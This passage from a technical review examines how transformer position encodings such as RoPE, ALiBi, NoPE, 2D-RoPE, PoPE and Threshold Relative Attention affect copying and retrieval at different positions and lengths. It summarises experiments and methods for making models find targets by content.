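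They then trained a two-layer model with periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, and larger six-layer models that used other position encodings. The training strings had up to 2,000 letters, and most consisted of repeated blocks. The table gives the share of strings of about 1,990 letters that each model copied perfectly, including the stop.

| Position encoding | Random letters | Blocks of about 100 identical letters | One letter throughout |
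|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| RoPE | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| ALiBi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| ALiBi with windowed heads | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Sine and cosine vectors | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Rotated values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each figure is an average over three training runs, and RoPE's results on single-letter strings varied widely between runs. The theorem can't explain these failures, because it doesn't cover RoPE, the sine and cosine vectors or the version of ALiBi in this experiment. It does cover the 16-bit NoPE model, but the strings here are far shorter than the length at which it guarantees failure.

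The model with rotated values also worked on longer strings. At lengths of 2,008 to 5,000 letters, its average accuracy was 0.980 on random strings, 0.996 on strings of blocks and 0.998 on single-letter strings. Its training had included no distances above 2,000, but it had included every individual remainder.

The four periods multiply to 5,005, so distances that differ by 5,005 have the same remainders. At 5,008 letters, accuracy fell to 0.0035 on random strings and 0.25 on strings of blocks. This sharp drop at the predicted length is strong evidence that the trained model uses the remainders. On single-letter strings, accuracy at that length ranged from 0.03 to 0.91 between runs. Confusing two positions in these strings usually does no harm, since both hold the same letter. It causes an error only if one of them holds the end marker.

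Guo and colleagues also applied the same periods to the queries and keys instead of the values. Despite longer training, this model copied no string of 2,000 letters perfectly. On strings of one repeated letter, it got every letter right but never stopped in the right place. It remains an open question whether another design could copy as efficiently using the same remainders in its logits.

### Viewing text in two dimensions

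RoPE models can in principle copy by position too, but they need more than one layer. Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer Transformer with a shift-invariant encoding can copy every binary string up to length five. An encoding is shift-invariant if the logits stay the same when every index increases by the same amount, as with RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE. The distance to the source depends on the string's length, and a single layer can't compute that length and then use it to find the token.

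A two-layer Transformer with RoPE can copy by position, up to a length that grows with the size of the model's weights. Wen and colleagues conclude that training, as well as architecture, makes models less likely to copy this way.

Their alternative, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row number and a column number. Each line break starts a new row and resets the column number to zero. Half of each query and key rotates according to the row, and the other half according to the column. Suppose the first line is "Input : 0 1 1 0" and the second is "Output : 0 1", with each item a token. The next token to copy is one row up and one column to the right of the last token. This offset is the same for a string of any length, so one head with a fixed two-dimensional offset can copy the whole string.

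One-layer models with 2D-RoPE, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times that length, and twelve-layer models did so at up to 100 times. Wen and colleagues also trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. The table gives their accuracy on strings in which one symbol was often much more common than the other.

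| Encoding | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6% | 26.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2D-RoPE | 100% | 100% | 92.0% | 61.8% |

The RoPE and 2D-RoPE models had similar average scores on common-sense questions (45.9 and 46.8). Results on a more repetitive kind of string are harder to use because the paper reports conflicting scores for the same 2D-RoPE model at 8,000 tokens, 87.3% in the main results and 1.8% in the appendix.

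The method also depends on line breaks. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break between the source and the copy with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage on longer strings, but a variant that learns its own row and column numbers still worked. Multi-line text would be a problem even with the line breaks in place. The copy of an n-line passage is at least n rows below its source, so the offset again depends on the length of the input.

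## Training and design changes that reduce reliance on position

Rotated values and 2D-RoPE help a model copy by position. Most other fixes aim instead to let a model find its target at any position, and the right fix depends on why the model fails. If the target is always at the same position in training, the training data has to change. If training never uses the later position vectors, the tokens need different position numbers. If distance interferes with content in the attention logit, the attention mechanism itself has to change.

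### Moving the target in the training data

In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) trained small Transformers to add two numbers written as text and give the remainder after division by 97, so the answer to "60+50" is 13. Each model had two layers, a learned absolute position encoding and room for 100 characters. The models were trained on half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and tested on the rest.

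The baseline models were trained on one fixed format with no filler before the sum, and scored 96.8% on new pairs in that format. Yudin then put filler text in front of the sum to move it to seven starting positions. Average accuracy fell to 14.9%, almost all of it from position 0, where the models scored 99.0%. They scored 0.7% at position 8 and at most 1.3% at the later positions, where guessing would give about 1%.

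Yudin's repair has four parts. The position curriculum uses filler to start the sum at a random position, between 10 and 30 in the first third of training, between 10 and 50 in the second, and between 10 and 70 in the last. Each pair of numbers appears in four versions, and a consistency loss penalises the model when its scores for the 97 possible answers differ between versions. Varied templates put the sum after plain filler, in natural-language text, or in a mixture of the two. Boundary markers are special tokens before and after the sum that the model can find by content.

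The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. The last column tests unfamiliar wording without boundary markers.

| Training | New pairs, trained format | Position 0 | Position 8 | Positions 16 to 64 | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.8% | 99.0% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Curriculum and consistency loss | 96.5% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 97.7% | 60.3% |
| All four parts | 96.0% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 97.7% | 80.5% |
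| All four parts, with ALiBi | 21.4% | 32.0% | 30.7% | 35.5% | 15.5% |

With all four parts, average accuracy over the seven positions rose to 73.7%, and accuracy on new wording with markers reached 94.5%. But accuracy fell to 5.0% at position 0, where the baseline was nearly perfect. Yudin had left positions 0 and 8 out of the curriculum as a stress test. The drop at position 0 shows that the models learned to find the sum across the trained range but did not become fully invariant to position.

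The vectors for positions 0 to 9 got some training, but those positions held filler and never the start of a sum. Starting the curriculum at position 0 would probably fix the two low scores, but it wouldn't show what happens beyond position 70, which the study did not test.

The curriculum and consistency loss raised accuracy on new wording from 1.2% to 60.3% without varied templates. That test also changed the sum's position, which probably caused much of the baseline's apparent difficulty with wording. The experiments don't show how much each change contributed, because the curriculum was always combined with the consistency loss, and the templates with the markers. Yudin also didn't examine the models' attention, so the models may have learned a separate rule for each starting position instead of searching by content.

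### Changing the position numbers

Adding filler makes training inputs longer, so training takes more compute. Renumbering the tokens can cover the same positions without adding any text. A random shift adds the same random number to every index, while randomised indices are drawn at random from a large range and sorted into ascending order. The table shows how two training steps might number the four tokens "d a c b" using indices from 1 to 20.

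| Numbering | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Random shift | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 15, 16, 17, 18 |
| Randomised indices | 3, 9, 10, 17 | 2, 5, 14, 19 |

With ordinary numbering, the vectors for indices 5 to 20 stay untrained, which caused pinning in the fixed-offset experiments. Both kinds of random numbering use these later vectors in the computation, so gradient descent can update them. Both also stop the model from relying on one absolute index, because the target's index keeps changing.

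A random shift of the position indices preserves every distance between tokens, so a model can still learn a relative offset, and a RoPE model is unaffected apart from rounding. Randomised indices change the distances and preserve only the order, so they can expose a RoPE model to large distances even when its training inputs are short.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, tried random shifts on tasks such as tracking nested brackets and deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The shifts improved accuracy on longer inputs but did not make it perfect. On the second task, the models also did worse on strings whose number of ones was rare in training, as if they counted the ones and then looked up whether the count was odd. Renumbering the tokens doesn't help when a longer string has a count of ones that the model has never seen.

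Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested randomised position indices on 15 tasks in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*. They trained on inputs of up to 40 tokens, drew the indices from 1 to 2,048, and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points on average. The table gives the best result from 30 runs for each encoding, averaged over the test lengths. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy for sorting and 50% for the other tasks.

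| Task | RoPE | RoPE, randomised | Learned absolute | Learned absolute, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort symbols | 30.6% | 99.6% | 25.9% | 99.5% |
| Reverse a string | 51.9% | 69.9% | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| Duplicate a string | 50.9% | 68.9% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.2% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 51.9% |

An older relative encoding did even better with randomised indices, reaching 95.1% on reversal. The learned encoding stayed near chance on reversing and duplicating, although its later vectors were now trained. Training the vectors is therefore not enough, because the model also has to learn how they relate to each other, and a table of 2,048 separate vectors has no built-in order.

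The range of indices has to be large enough for the longest test input, so the developer must know that length in advance. A larger range also gives each index less training. In this experiment, the average training input had about 20 tokens spread over 2,048 indices, so a given index appeared in about 1% of training steps. The spacing also differs between training and testing, since 20 tokens are about 98 indices apart on average and 500 tokens are about 4 apart. Ruoss and colleagues also note that attention can still become less focused on longer inputs.

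Randomised indices make it harder to learn exact distances, which matter in ordinary language. In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 32.09 with randomised indices and 31.61 with an ordinary learned encoding.

A more recent method draws the indices from a continuous range, so a token's index might be 3.7. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) applied this method to wave vectors, RoPE and ALiBi in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*. They report better results on longer inputs and on common-sense questions.

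### Mixing layers with and without RoPE

Relative encodings remove the absolute index from the logit formula, which prevents the kind of pinning caused by untrained vectors. But distance can still override content in a RoPE head. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* proves that as inputs grow longer, RoPE loses its bias toward nearby tokens, and a key that scores higher than another key at one position may score lower than it at a different position.

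One solution is to use RoPE in some layers and no position encoding in others. Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, using models with 8 billion parameters. A model without any position encoding did worse than a RoPE model on all five standard benchmarks they used, scoring 76.9% against 81.1% on easy science questions, for example. The researchers then trained a model that alternated between the two kinds of layer.

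The NoPE and RoPE layers took on different roles without being explicitly trained to do so. When the model had to find a sentence hidden in a long document, the NoPE layers gave that sentence much more attention than the RoPE layers did. The RoPE layers mostly attended to recent tokens.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on inputs of up to 65,536 tokens and tested them at 128,000 tokens. They also varied RoPE's base, since a larger base slows the rotations and lets RoPE heads attend further back. The table gives the models' scores for finding the hidden sentence. A score of 10 is close to perfect.

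| Layers | RoPE base | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All RoPE | 2 million | 7.40 |
| Alternating | 10,000 | 8.04 |
| Alternating | 2 million | 7.02 |
| Alternating | 4 million | 6.20 |
| Alternating, with RoPE layers limited to the latest 8,192 tokens | 10,000 | 9.56 |

With the same base of 2 million, the mixed model did slightly worse than the pure RoPE model. Keeping the RoPE layers local produced the benefit, and limiting how far back they could attend produced the largest gain. In the NoPE layers, the hidden sentence received about 7.7% of the attention with the smallest base and 3.7% with the largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that RoPE layers with a longer reach add noise that makes retrieval harder for the NoPE layers.

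The final design has three RoPE layers for every NoPE layer, and each RoPE layer attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens. After training on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, it scored 74.8 on a set of retrieval tasks at 256,000 tokens, compared with 57.1 for a pure RoPE model. It did about as well as the RoPE model on short tasks, with small gains on some and a drop on the easy science questions.

Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, found that three RoPE heads for every NoPE head worked best in most of their comparisons. A larger share of NoPE heads made the models worse on inputs longer than those in training. The NoPE heads were more likely to have the target among their 64 most-attended tokens, but they spread their attention widely. The Kimi-K3 model leaves RoPE out of its full-attention layers.

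Wide attention makes dilution worse as inputs get longer. To counter this, Liu, He and Qiu multiplied the logits in NoPE layers by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length. They trained their models on inputs of 4,096 (2^12) tokens, so at 32,768 (2^15) tokens the factor is 15/12, or 1.25.

Suppose the target's logit is 10 above every other logit. By the earlier bound, its weight is at least 0.84 at 4,096 tokens but could fall to 0.40 at 32,768. At the longer length, the extra factor raises the margin to 12.5 and the minimum weight to 0.89. The factor helps only if the head already gives the target the highest logit.

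Mixing RoPE and NoPE layers doesn't guarantee that a model selects by content. A RoPE layer can write a position tag into the residual stream, and a later NoPE head can match that tag. Yang and colleagues note that position information from the RoPE layers remains available in their mixed model. A model could therefore pass a vector-swap test in its NoPE layers and still retrieve by position.

### Leaving the slow pairs unrotated

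A model can also mix rotated and unrotated coordinates within each head. Barbero and colleagues proposed p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction *p* of the coordinate pairs. RoPE heads tend to use the slowest pairs for content, and without rotation a match in those pairs adds the same amount to the attention score at any distance.

They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with several versions of RoPE:

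| Encoding | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter removed | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter removed | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters removed | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| No rotation (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Removing the slowest quarter of the rotary frequencies did not raise perplexity and slightly lowered it on Wikipedia text, but removing much more made the models worse. Barbero and colleagues expected larger benefits on long inputs but lacked the resources to test them, so they trained and tested only on inputs of 8,000 tokens. Perplexity also doesn't show whether attention heads follow a target that has moved.

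*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) leaves some coordinates unrotated and rotates the others fast. It attributes RoPE's problems on long inputs to the disruption of attention sinks, which let a head avoid copying anything when there is nothing useful to copy. Sinks depend on queries and keys forming separate clusters, as they do in short inputs. In longer inputs, slow rotations reach new angles and break up this separation. The paper reports that the change helped models of 1 and 3 billion parameters handle longer inputs without further training.

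Multi-head latent attention also leaves part of each key unrotated. But the earlier tests of its compressed vector showed that unrotated coordinates can still carry position information.

### Stopping content from changing the preferred distance

In an ordinary RoPE pair, a token's identity can change the distance at which its logit peaks. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, remove this effect with an encoding called PoPE. For a query at index $i$ and a key at index $j$, the logit before scaling is

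$$a_{i,j} = \sum_c \mu(q_{i,c})\,\mu(k_{j,c})\cos\big((j-i)\,\theta_c + \delta_c\big), \qquad \mu(x) = \ln(1+e^x)$$

Each entry $c$ of the query and key has its own frequency $\theta_c$. The function $\mu$ turns the entry into a positive number that sets the weight of that frequency. Training also sets a shift $\delta_c$ for each frequency, the same for all tokens. Content can therefore change the height of each cosine curve but not where it peaks.

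PoPE and RoPE were compared on a task that requires both content and position, in which the model must find the character at a given distance from another character. In the string "k p d x m", for example, the character two places to the left of "x" is "p". Over three runs, PoPE averaged 94.8% accuracy and RoPE averaged 11.2%.

The gains in language modelling were smaller. Perplexity fell from 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters, and from 15.85 to 15.45 in one with 774 million. Average accuracy on six standard tasks rose by 0.9, 0.02 and 0.7 percentage points at the three model sizes. The models trained on inputs of 1,024 tokens. On inputs ten times longer, perplexity stayed fairly stable with PoPE but got much worse with RoPE.

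The language gains may not come from separating content and position. In one test, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues replaced $\mu$ with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Content still couldn't move the peaks, yet perplexity in the smallest model was 21.55, the same as with RoPE. The smooth shape of $\mu$ therefore seems to matter too.

With PoPE, distance can also still reverse a preference. Suppose that at one frequency, two keys have strengths of 2 and 1, and the query has a strength of 1. At a distance where the cosine is 1, their logits are 2 and 1, but where it is −0.5, they are −1 and −0.5, so the weaker match scores higher. Other frequencies may compensate, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they will. The published implementation also needs twice as much memory for queries and keys.

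### Measuring distance after removing irrelevant tokens

Adding irrelevant text increases the distance to a target and gives the softmax more tokens to divide attention among. Opper and colleagues address both problems with Threshold Relative Attention (TRA). A head first computes the ordinary content score $s_{i,j} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$ and removes every key whose score is zero or negative. It then measures distance by counting only the keys that remain:

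$$a_{i,j} = \begin{cases} s_{i,j} + n_{i,j}\ln\delta_i & \text{if } s_{i,j} > 0 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $n_{i,j}$ is the number of remaining keys from $j$ up to the query, including $j$. The model computes $\delta_i$, a number between 0 and 1, from the vector at the query token. A smaller $\delta_i$ gives a stronger preference for recent keys.

Suppose someone's address appears twice in a text, 400 and 100 tokens before the question, and the correct answer is the later one. If the head keeps only the two addresses, their distances are 2 and 1, because the distance $n$ is effectively a group index that counts backwards through the relevant items. With equal content scores and $\delta$ = 0.1, the later address gets a weight of 0.91 and the earlier one 0.09. Adding 1,000 irrelevant tokens changes neither weight, as long as the head removes them all.

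Opper and colleagues trained four-layer models on inputs of up to 50 tokens. The induction task was to find what followed an earlier occurrence of a symbol, and the copying task used strings made from ten symbols. The Forgetting Transformer in the table also learns how strongly to favour recent tokens, but it counts every token when measuring distance.

| Task and input length | RoPE | Randomised indices | Forgetting Transformer | TRA |
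|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, 50 to 100 | 7.9% | 45.4% | 15.0% | 100% |
| Induction, 200 to 300 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Copying, 50 to 100 | 4.4% | 27.0% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Copying, 200 to 300 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 98.2% |

In another task, models had to find the symbol right after either the first or the last occurrence of a trigger. RoPE scored 99.3% for the first occurrence but only 38.1% for the last, while TRA scored 95.6% and 99.8%. TRA's preference for recent keys made the task easier for the last occurrence and slightly harder for the first.

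TRA did not harm ordinary language modelling. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 30.04, compared with 30.11 for RoPE. After training on windows of 128 tokens, its perplexity kept falling as the windows grew to 4,096 tokens.

TRA depends on the content score separating relevant from irrelevant keys. If the target scores below zero, the head can't attend to it. If an irrelevant key passes that threshold, it adds to the distance of every key before it. TRA may also help little with copying a long run of one letter, because a content score that ignores position gives every letter in the run the same value. The language models in these tests had only about 100 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

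### When removing position information does harm

Yudin's ALiBi models show that a design less tied to absolute position can prevent a model from learning the task. They had all four parts of the repair but reached only 21.4% accuracy on new pairs. In the shift test, their accuracy was between 31% and 40% at every starting position, so they were much less sensitive to position than the baseline, but they still got most sums wrong. That test drew pairs at random and may have included some from training, which could explain why its scores were higher than those on new pairs.

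Yudin suggests that the learned position vectors helped the model group digits into numbers and find where each number ended. That is plausible, because "12" and "21" contain the same digits. But ALiBi also provides information about distance, and the study tried only one version, with 5,000 training steps. The failure of this combination doesn't show that relative encodings can't support addition.

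Position also matters in tasks that seem to depend on content. When Liu, He and Qiu's mixed models had to retrieve information from inputs of 4,096 tokens, adding random noise to the RoPE heads reduced accuracy more than adding it to the NoPE heads, possibly because finding a fact by content often needs an earlier step that uses position. For example, an induction head can match a repeated token only after another head has copied each token's predecessor.

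Training can be less stable without a position encoding (NoPE). Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) found this instability in some models in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, and rotating even a small part of each query and key reduced it. The encoding can also be removed after training. According to *Massive Activations in DroPE*, Gelberg and colleagues removed RoPE from a trained model and then recalibrated the model, which allowed longer inputs while preserving its abilities.

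### Checking whether a repair worked

A repair can raise the average score without changing how the model finds its target, so it helps to repeat the earlier tests at positions and lengths not seen in training. If a developer retrains the city model on records with the city anywhere from slot 3 to slot 7, the output test should also put the city in slots 1, 2, 8 and 9. It should vary the record's length separately from the city's slot, because either can cause errors.

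The results should include a separate score for each position. In Yudin's study, the average score was 73.7%, but the score at position 0 was only 5.0%. The test should also include the original format, since a fix can make the model worse at inputs it previously handled well. If the developer tries several settings, the final scores should come from examples that were not used to choose between them.

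The next step is to swap the city with another entry at these untrained positions and see where the attention goes. This can show why a repaired model still fails.

| Attention when the city is outside the trained range | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on a slot from the trained range | Pinning or a learned position rule | More varied positions or randomised indices |
| Is highest on the city, but with a small weight | Dilution | Larger logits on long inputs, or removing irrelevant keys |
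| Splits between the city and a neighbouring entry | The head can't distinguish the two | Stronger content matching, or faster rotations if only position separates them |
| Goes mostly to the city, but the answer is wrong | A later step fails | Training or changing the later layers |

Swapping entries in the prompt and swapping vectors at the head can give different results, so the check needs both. If attention follows the city's vector when the vectors are swapped, but doesn't follow the city when the record is rewritten, the head is probably matching a position tag.

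Patching can then show what the last token's vector encodes just before the readout. Suppose one record has Paris in slot 9 and a surname in slot 4, while another has Rome in slot 4. The developer runs the model on both records and copies that vector from the second run into the first. If the vector specifies a city, the model should output "Paris". If it specifies slot 4, the model should output the surname, and if it already contains the answer, the model should output "Rome".

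The developer should also patch or ablate the heads that followed the old rule, to check whether the model still uses it. The model that learned to trace variables through short programs still used its first-line shortcut after its accuracy had passed 99.9%. A repaired model may likewise keep a position rule that agrees with the content rule on every training input. The two rules will then give different answers only when the target moves to a position it didn't occupy in training.
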